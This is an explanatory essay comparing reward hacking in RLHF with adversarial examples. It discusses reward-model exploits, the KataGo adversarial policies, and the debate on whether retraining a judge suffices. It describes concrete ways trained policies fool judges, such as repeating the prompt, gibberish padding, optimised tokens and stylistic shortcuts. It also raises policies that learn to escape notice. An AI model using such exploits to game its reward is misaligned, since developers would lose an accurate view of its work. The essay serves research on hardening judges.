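# Policy optimization and norm-bounded perturbation as models of attack on an AI judge

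## Two ways to attack a judge

A judge is a model that scores the responses of another model. Developers of language models use judges to select training data and screen outputs, but the use with the largest consequences is reinforcement learning, in which the judge's score serves as the reward. The language model writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure at the same scale, such as whether a person would find an answer helpful. Judges sometimes score a response too high, and training pushes the model toward such responses because an undeserved high score raises the reward as much as a deserved one. The result, usually called reward hacking, is that the judge's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls.

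Researchers often compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, an older problem in machine learning in which someone slightly alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. More than a decade of work on adversarial examples has produced exact definitions, defenses and several theorems. Whether any of this work applies to judges depends on how similar the two attacks are. An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing one input by less than a fixed amount, which is called a norm-bounded perturbation. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, and with it the probability of every response the model might give. This process is called policy optimization because the model being trained is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

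### How a judge learns to score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard RLHF procedure in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences and train a judge, here a reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the judge's scores.

The preferences are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

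$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs. A pair that the judge orders correctly by 3 points adds about 0.05 to this loss, and a pair that it orders wrongly by 3 points adds about 3.05. The judge itself is often the instruction-following model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe.

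Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so the loss makes a score meaningful only relative to other scores for that prompt. The pairs also usually come from the instruction-following model's own responses, so the loss doesn't directly determine the scores of responses unlike those the model tends to write.

Some judges need no preference pairs of their own. A developer can prompt a general language model with the scoring criteria, the question and, if there is one, the correct answer, then take the score from its reply. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge for mathematics, where one correct answer may have many equivalent written forms. A process reward model scores the separate steps of a chain of reasoning.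 Developers also combine these types of judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes how they have replaced some of the human labels in RLHF with model judgments, and have graded safety by combining a prompted language model with written rules.

*HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs in which one response is genuine and the other contains a deliberate trick. On average the models preferred the genuine response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Several fell below chance on particular tricks, and one chose correctly in only 21% of the pairs that tested "hedge stripping". Larger models were not always better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick.

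AI judges can fail in crude ways. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for responses that leading reward models overrate. One of these judges gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to responses without punctuation. Each of these is an exploit, a kind of response that the judge scores well above its true quality (the quality it is meant to measure).

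### The adversarial example

The best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after a change too small to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

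Written as mathematics, the attacker starts from an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $L$ for its loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. The perturbation set consists of all the altered inputs within that limit.

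Goodfellow and colleagues solved the problem approximately in one step. They computed the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, then moved every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. They argued that such small changes are enough because neural networks behave almost linearly. If a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts its output by $\varepsilon m n$. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version that takes many small steps and moves back inside the perturbation set whenever a step would leave it.

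Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right no matter which member of the input's perturbation set the attacker substitutes. Nobody can check every member for a large network, so in practice researchers run a strong attack and report the classifier's accuracy under that attack, which may be higher than its true robust accuracy.

The standard defense, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the developer finds damaging perturbations of the current training images and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those:

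$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that an ordinary network of the type they used labels 95.2% of test images correctly when they are unaltered, but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%.

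The choice of perturbation set is partly a convention. A small $\varepsilon$ makes sense for photographs because people cannot see the change, so the correct label stays the same. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that researchers have also used rotations and smooth distortions, and that the right choice depends on the domain.

### Optimizing a policy against a judge

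In reinforcement learning no one supplies an input to alter. The policy $\pi$ samples its own responses, and training changes $\pi$ to increase the following quantity, here in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the judge's average score on the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures the drift. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference policy gives it, averaged over the policy's samples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of score are deducted for each nat of drift.

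According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the judge is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, since it slows training and may not improve results.

For a given judge and a given $\beta$, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

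$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training only approaches this policy, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean scoring every possible response. A typical algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each, and makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

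To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: an adequate answer, a good answer, and an exploit that merely repeats the prompt, which this judge overrates. The reference policy produces the exploit once in a thousand samples. At $\beta = 1$ the adequate answer gets weight $0.6 \times e^{1} = 1.63$, the good answer $0.399 \times e^{2} = 2.95$ and the exploit $0.001 \times e^{5} = 0.15$. Dividing each weight by the total, 4.73, gives the new probabilities. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponents double.

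| Response | Judge's score | True quality | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate answer | 1 | 1 | 60.0% | 34.5% | 9.2% |
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | 39.9% | 62.4% | 45.2% |
| Repeats the prompt | 5 | 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| *Average score* | | | 1.40 | 1.75 | 3.28 |
| *Average true quality* | | | 1.40 | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| *KL divergence (nats)* | | | 0 | 0.20 | 2.68 |

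At $\beta = 1$, training raises true quality. The exploit is thirty times as common as before, but the shift from adequate to good answers outweighs it. Halving the penalty nearly doubles the judge's average score again, but true quality falls below its starting point. The judge is the same in both columns. It scores the exploit 3 points above the good answer, so optimization multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the good answer by $e^{3/\beta}$, which is 20 at $\beta = 1$ and 403 at $\beta = 0.5$.

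Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to put the same kind of pressure on a judge, and it requires no training. The developer draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, has the judge score them, and keeps the top one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) lists it beside RLHF as a standard use of reward models. Like policy optimization, it can only promote responses the reference policy already produces, and it promotes them according to the judge's score. The number of draws limits this pressure. A response can win only if it is among the $n$ draws, so its probability grows by at most a factor of $n$, and the KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed $\log n$.

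In the example above, best-of-n sampling returns the exploit whenever it appears in the sample. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time and raises average true quality to 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, and average true quality drops to 0.74.

### The claim at issue

Adversarially trained image classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, as the CIFAR-10 figures suggest, and the gap has persisted. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers with conventionally trained counterparts. Where the accuracy of exactly the same architecture was known, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of perturbation. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack, well above the 2017 results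 but still 5.9 points short of the best conventional model on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss is unavoidable, and prove it for a simple artificial task. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also reports the opposite view, that current training methods may be to blame. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, called the loss a "robustness tax" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay applies the tax to machine learning systems in general, and rates learned reward models as at high risk of exploitation by the systems they help to train. Together, these points suggest that a judge hardened enough to withstand reinforcement learning would rank ordinary responses less accurately.

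That expectation applies a result about perturbed images to a judge that a policy is being optimized against. Perturbation attacks on judges also exist, and they fall somewhere between these two cases. Tamber and colleagues start from a response that annotators rejected and edit its characters, words or tokens, for up to 512 steps, until the judge scores it above the response that annotators chose. For adversarial training, they also shift the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, keeping the shift within a fixed straight-line distance. This is the closest equivalent in text to an invisible change of pixels. A policy in training has no original response to stay close to, nobody has defined a set of allowed perturbations for it, and its developers want a useful model at the end.

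| | Norm-bounded perturbation | Policy optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One given input | The probabilities of all responses, across all prompts |
| What limits the change | A fixed distance $\varepsilon$ from the original input | Usually a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over responses |
| Method of search | Steps or edits around the input, often guided by the gradient of the model under attack | Sampling responses, scoring them, and making the high scorers more likely |
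| What counts as success | A wrong label or, for a judge, a rejected response that outscores the chosen one | A higher average score from the judge; reward hacking if true quality stalls or falls |

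## The view that a policy in training is an adversary

Many safety researchers consider the differences between the two attacks secondary. Adversarial examples and reward hacking both come from a search for inputs that a learned model gets wrong, and such searches usually succeed. On this view, a policy in training is an adversary because of what its training maximizes, even if nobody intends harm.

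### Exploitable helpers

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes the fullest case for this view. It distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as a judge, that developers use to train or check it. The essay assumes that helpers are exploitable by default, since FAR.AI knows of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack. In reinforcement learning, if the judge's score is the reward, the main system can increase its reward by exploiting the judge. An alignment method that relies on a learned judge therefore faces the unsolved problem of adversarial robustness.

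How likely an exploit is depends on the main system's ability to find one and on its incentive to do so. Ability grows with computing power and with access to the helper, which may range from a rough idea of how it works to its full weights. The attacker need not be clever. It may be only "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. The essay rates five families of alignment methods on both counts:

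| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work, for example by debating it) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the model copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (a model consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result) | High | Low | Medium |
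| Auditing tools (tests and inspections of the main system) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective, and they are not based on measurements. They depend mostly on the incentive column. Imitation learning rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations, so a model gains little by exploiting a helper. An auditing tool gives the model no reward, but some pressure to exploit it remains if developers abandon training runs that fail an audit and try again with other settings.

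People can correct a judge during training when they notice an exploit. The essay accepts that this helps but warns that the main system may find exploits faster than people can correct them. Some of its readers disputed that claim. The essay gives a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI arrives, 45% that it will be solved afterward, and 35% that it will never be solved. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

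Given those odds, FAR.AI puts more hope in training methods that tolerate a flawed judge. It suggests, for example, periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it under the current, corrected judge. The judge could then fail on an exploit once, as long as it did not fail on the same one again.

### A trained attacker in Go

The essay's main evidence that exploits can persist as AI systems become more capable comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position.

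Most earlier attacks on systems like KataGo perturbed what the system observes. One attack on KataGo from the same period added two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an opponent with that power would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. Their attacker is a second Go-playing policy, which can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers trained the adversary much as one would train a policy against a frozen judge. It started from random weights, played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict replies, but it could not read the network's weights. The researchers began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

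Training their first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

So they trained another adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's network often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

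The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues were looking for that pattern, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not count as an attack. Reward hacking shows up in a similar way, as a gap between the judge's scores and an independent measure of quality.

KataGo's developers responded with a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version of KataGo that used only 32 search steps. After further training against the hardened versions, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 steps, still by capturing a ring.

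Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put more effort into the defense. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. They then trained another adversary with less than 5% of the compute used for the defended program, and it won 81% of games against that program at 512 search steps. This adversary also relied on a ring, but one with a slightly different shape. Replacing KataGo's network with another architecture did not remove the weakness either.

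These results show that a policy can find serious exploits in a very capable system through legal play, with no norm bound. But the Go adversary was less constrained than a language model in RLHF. Its training did not penalize drift from a reference policy, and it only had to be good at beating KataGo.

### The comparison from 2016 to 2026

The comparison goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. They wrote that a machine learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", and that the relationship is uneven because the system learns while the reward function stays fixed. They proposed making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the system rates highly but a human rates poorly. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks. They also listed ordinary adversarial training as a remedy,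 but warned that adversarial examples are only one form of reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, even if its reward function contains no neural network.

Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and colleagues, applied the idea to learned judges. It reproduces an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent on its scores. The reward model's scores kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. The paper attributes some reward hacking to adversarial inputs. It notes that, unlike the attacker in most research on adversarial examples, an agent may be unable to give the reward model any input it likes, because it has to produce the input through its actions. It also says that no rigorous general definition of an adversarial perturbation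 is known.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) drop most of these qualifications. They argue that a model standing in for human goals has to withstand whatever is optimizing against it, and they equate this with adversarial robustness. They mean robustness to more than invisible changes, since the same paper advises researchers not to focus too heavily on small norm-bounded perturbations.

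By 2026 this description had become common in work on judges. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy in RLHF as an adaptive adversary. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns the contest into a training method. A "Hacker" policy searches for exploits in a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activity. The Auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious responses during RLHF.

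*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes repeated rounds of RLHF as a game between two players. In round $t$ one player fits a reward model $\hat R_t$ to all the human data so far. The other trains the policy with the highest value under that model:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi V_\pi(\hat R_t).$$

The paper calls this policy the adversary "that finds the biggest exploit", but the formula does not guarantee that it will. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of true quality $q$ and an error $e$. A pure attacker would maximize $e$, but policy optimization maximizes $q+e$, and a response can score highly by being good. The two objectives favor similar responses only when error varies much more than quality among the responses the policy can reach.

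An experiment by Bukharin and colleagues suggests that a policy in ordinary training is a far weaker adversary than one built to attack, at least by a strict measure. They trained a policy to raise a target judge's score while lowering a second judge's, which approximates maximizing $e$. For comparison, they trained an ordinary RLHF policy for three times the duration that gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the target judge scored a response above the reference policy's average while a stronger "gold" judge scored it about two standard deviations below. On test prompts, the policy trained to attack succeeded every time and the overtrained policy succeeded 1.3% of the time. Two standard methods that perturb existing text never succeeded.

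Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, go furthest in treating different attacks as degrees of the same thing. They test process reward models for mathematics under what they describe as increasing adversarial pressure, first with edits to existing solutions, then with token strings found using the judge's gradients, and finally with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced policies that scored above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the competition problems.

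However, a judge's resistance to edits and gradient attacks did not reliably predict which weaknesses a policy would find. Adding 100 optimized tokens to flawed solutions raised the average score given by a small judge, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack on Qwen-7B lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44, so this judge resisted it completely. Qwen-7B still failed in reinforcement learning, because it rewarded minimal text that avoided errors by saying almost nothing. Similarly, rewording or padding a solution barely changed the scores of the judges tested, yet Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the reward gained in reinforcement learning to stylistic shortcuts.

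### What the view predicts

If a policy in training is an adversary, adversarial training should protect judges as it protects classifiers, and a hardened judge should withstand more optimization before reward hacking begins. Bukharin and colleagues consider the time until hacking the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness, and they report that it roughly tripled with their hardened judges. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Hendrycks and Mazeika, describes researchers' hope that making a judge hard enough to game could push optimization toward doing the task properly.

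Stronger judges do seem to take longer to hack. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested language models prompted to grade mathematics and found that, within one model family, policies hacked the weaker judges sooner. Exploiting a weak judge's arithmetic errors does not explain the difference, since such errors appeared in 10 of 40 cases under the weakest judge and 9 of 40 under the strongest. None of these judges was adversarially trained, so the result concerns capability more than hardening.

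It is less clear that hardening ever ends. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked, but in Go nine rounds did not protect KataGo from a freshly trained attacker. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers robustness especially important for judges used in training, but warns that adversarial training may remove one easily discovered kind of attack and leave others in place. DeepMind therefore advises developers to check a finished model with techniques that weren't used to train it, since a policy that no longer shows its judge bad behavior may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge misses.

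The view also implies that hardening a judge will reduce its accuracy, an effect called the "robustness tax." FAR.AI's evidence for this tax comes from image classifiers under norm-bounded perturbations. The Go results don't support the prediction, because Tseng and colleagues expect no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attack in a zero-sum game. Tamber and colleagues report that adversarial training can make judges more accurate. The prediction of lost accuracy therefore depends much more on the comparison with image classifiers than the prediction of delayed hacking does.

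FAR.AI calls the earlier research inconclusive because most of it studied settings very different from alignment. Some of the differences make a defender's task harder, since a realistic attacker does not have to stay within a small distance of any original input, while others make it easier, since a judge may only need to avoid catastrophic mistakes. The essay's example is a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a crash and, by mistake, 3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. A car trained on these rewards would waste its passengers' time near such signs but would not crash.

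## The view that a judge need only be right about what the policy produces

During RLHF training, developers can sample new responses from the policy, ask people to compare them, and retrain the judge on those comparisons. Some researchers conclude that the judge does not need worst-case robustness. On this view, it can be wrong about almost every possible response, provided it is right about the ones the current policy produces and retraining keeps it right as the policy changes.

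### Poor robustness as a need for more labels

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for this view in the discussion that followed *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. If the policy finds an exploit, the exploit turns up among the responses that people label, they mark it down, and the retrained judge stops rewarding it. Other exploits do no harm until the policy produces them, and then people can correct those too. So developers need only a judge that captures people's preferences near the current policy, and each batch of labels lets them optimize a little further.

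On this view, poor robustness matters mainly because it means training needs more labels. Greenblatt expected the number of labels to stay manageable, because larger models seemed to need fewer and companies have a commercial interest in reducing it further. The policy must not fool the human labelers, but he treated that as a separate problem.

The earlier example with three possible responses shows why the labels have to be fresh. The reference policy repeats the prompt once in a thousand samples, so 200 of its responses have an 18% chance of including this exploit. After optimization at $\beta = 1$, the exploit makes up 3.1% of samples, so 200 responses contain about six instances. Average true quality is still rising at that point, so labelers can find the exploit before it does net damage. If the retrained judge gives the exploit its true score of 0, halving the penalty raises true quality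 to 1.83, whereas with the original judge it lowered true quality to 0.99.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who also worked on the attacks on KataGo, came to accept part of this. He agreed that in ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback, the problem amounts to label efficiency. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, making it useless but probably not dangerous.

But Gleave thought the number of labels could become enormous. It might grow linearly if the judge generalizes well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to label most exploits one by one. For example, if a response can freely combine 20 tricks, a judge that learns to discount each trick separately needs 20 corrections, while a judge that has to see every combination needs about a million. In such a case, Gleave wrote, developers might as well drop the judge and let people reward the policy directly.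 He also saw no reason why retraining on the policy's exploits should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which improves models but leaves them vulnerable.

Greenblatt pointed to the commercial success of RLHF. Gleave replied that it may have worked so far because the pretrained model already knows how to do the task, and a few labels are enough to elicit that behavior. It would take many more steps of reinforcement learning to teach a model to do something much better than people can. He still expected hacking to outpace the labels during such a run, as the essay had warned.

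### Rolling the policy back

The exchange also made FAR.AI's rollback idea more specific. In Gleave's version, each time developers retrain the judge on labels for the policy's latest responses, they return the policy to the last checkpoint. They can repeat this until people approve of the outcome, and only then move the checkpoint forward. Exploits still use up labels and computing power, but the policy that developers keep has not been shaped by the exploits people caught. Gleave expected the method to be much less label-efficient than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the slowdown to measure the robustness tax.

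Greenblatt asked how this would improve safety. He thought a policy that fools its judge would merely be less useful, and that companies would notice and fix the problem early because even weak models do it. Gleave worried that once training has rewarded bad behavior, some part of the model may be working against its developers, and that later corrections could either remove that part or train it to escape notice. Greenblatt doubted that briefly exploiting a judge would much affect how the model generalizes. Gleave thought either outcome was possible, and said he would worry about exploitable judges even if developers restarted the policy after every update.

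### Reward on the situations met in training

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, reaches a similar conclusion from the mechanics of training. Turner argues against "robust grading", the attempt to write an objective that stays correct however hard a capable system optimizes it. He is 95% confident that objectives of this kind will always have inputs that fool them. But he considers the attempt unnecessary, because a reward affects a model only through the updates it causes. In a basic policy-gradient method, the average update points in the direction

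$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $A(x,y)$ is the amount by which a response's score exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. The expectation runs over the policy's own samples, so a score matters only if the policy produces the response that earns it. If the policy produces some exploit once in a billion samples, a run of ten million samples has about a 1% chance of including it. A norm-bounded attacker, by contrast, needs only a single bad member of the perturbation set.

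Turner compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that is not the final goal. Turner would therefore focus on the rewards given early and midway through training, while the model's values are forming and people can still supervise it. The argument does not cover a system that deliberately searches for plans its judge will overrate. Turner thinks people should avoid designing such systems.

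Some readers of Turner's essays objected that the reward still has to be right in the situations that do occur. For example, a trainer who regularly mistakes cubic zirconia for diamond will teach an AI to pursue the wrong thing. Turner answered that even if developers must reward every actual situation carefully, that is far weaker than requiring a guarantee over all possible situations.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of an AI that earns a reward for a picture of diamonds because its trainers mistake the picture for real diamonds. The AI may come to value pictures, and if it is capable, it would then pursue them very effectively. Shah also argued that a system can safely optimize an imperfect judge's score as long as that particular system cannot exploit the judge's errors. Turner thought values could be somewhat wrong without spoiling the result, much as two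 students with slightly different motives can both do well at school.

Turner's argument greatly reduces the number of responses a judge must be right about, but policy optimization keeps changing which responses those are, and it favors the ones the judge overrates. Gleave made a related point to Greenblatt, agreeing that a judge needs to be robust only in the region the policy is likely to explore, but saying that current judges are not robust enough even there.

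### How much retraining helps

A fixed judge becomes less suitable as the policy drifts, even if developers trained it on unlimited data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this from the assumption that no judge of the chosen type can represent human preferences exactly. Training can therefore only approximate those preferences, and it finds the approximation that works best on the training data. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve is usually not the best fit for the next.

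Their remedy reuses the old labels. When retraining the judge, they multiply the loss on each labeled pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

so that pairs which the current policy would often produce count for more. Retraining after every update would be too expensive, so they do it at intervals. In tests on summarization and chatbot tasks, the method outperformed standard RLHF.

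Old labels have limits even when they are reweighted. In the three-response example, a pair made up of the exploit and the good answer has a weight of 49 at $\beta = 1$ and 517 at $\beta = 0.5$, so training depends heavily on a few rare pairs. If the original data contain no example of an exploit, reweighting cannot add one. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error that is proportional to the largest possible weight. One of its two terms shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping that term constant when the largest weight doubles takes four times as many labels. For the optimal policy, the weights grow roughly exponentially as the penalty weakens. This gives some support to Gleave's fear of exponential growth, at least for labels from an old policy, since labels on fresh samples need no weights.

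Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of collecting fresh labels over four rounds. In each round they sampled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, had a 7-billion-parameter "gold" judge label them in place of people, trained a much smaller judge on the labels, and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold judge's score fell below zero once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats. When each round started from the original policy, the score after four rounds stayed positive even at high drift. Training the smaller judge on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the newest ones. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after four.

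The experiment also tested something close to Gleave's rollback. Starting every round from the original policy gave the most reliable results. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy hacked its judge again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

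So a hacked policy can be hard to repair with better labels, which counts against Greenblatt's expectation that RLHF degrades gracefully. But Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's responses becoming too similar for further training to improve them much. They did not find the hidden opposition that Gleave feared, but their 410-million-parameter policy was hardly capable of it.

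In this experiment, labels arrived only after thousands of optimization steps. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, shortened the delay to a single batch of 64 prompts. Their system at Google DeepMind samples 16 responses to each prompt, obtains a comparison between two of them, and updates both the judge and the policy before the next batch. It penalizes drift from a running average of the policy's recent weights, so the policy can move far from where it started as long as it moves gradually. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. The team projects that the gap will widen, so that a million labels would match conventional RLHF with a billion.

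These numbers support Greenblatt's view on label efficiency, though some of the gain comes from using the judge's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Frequent updates alone were not enough. Asghari and colleagues report that the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response.

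The labels also came from a simulator, a larger judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator measured final performance, so a policy that learned to fool it would have counted as a success. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues has the same limitation, so neither experiment tests Greenblatt's assumption that the labelers themselves cannot be fooled.

Other recent methods update the judge with fewer human labels or none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains one model to write critiques and another to score them. At each step, the method updates the scorer on examples with human feedback, then applies it to the rest. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts from old preference labels and keeps adapting the judge to the policy's current responses, which sped up training and improved results on new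 prompts. *CoRe* (2026) takes the same approach to video generation, refitting the judge on the generator's latest samples. It attributes hacking to a lack of supervision in the regions that optimization creates, rather than to general inaccuracy in the judge.

### Frozen judges and work that people cannot check

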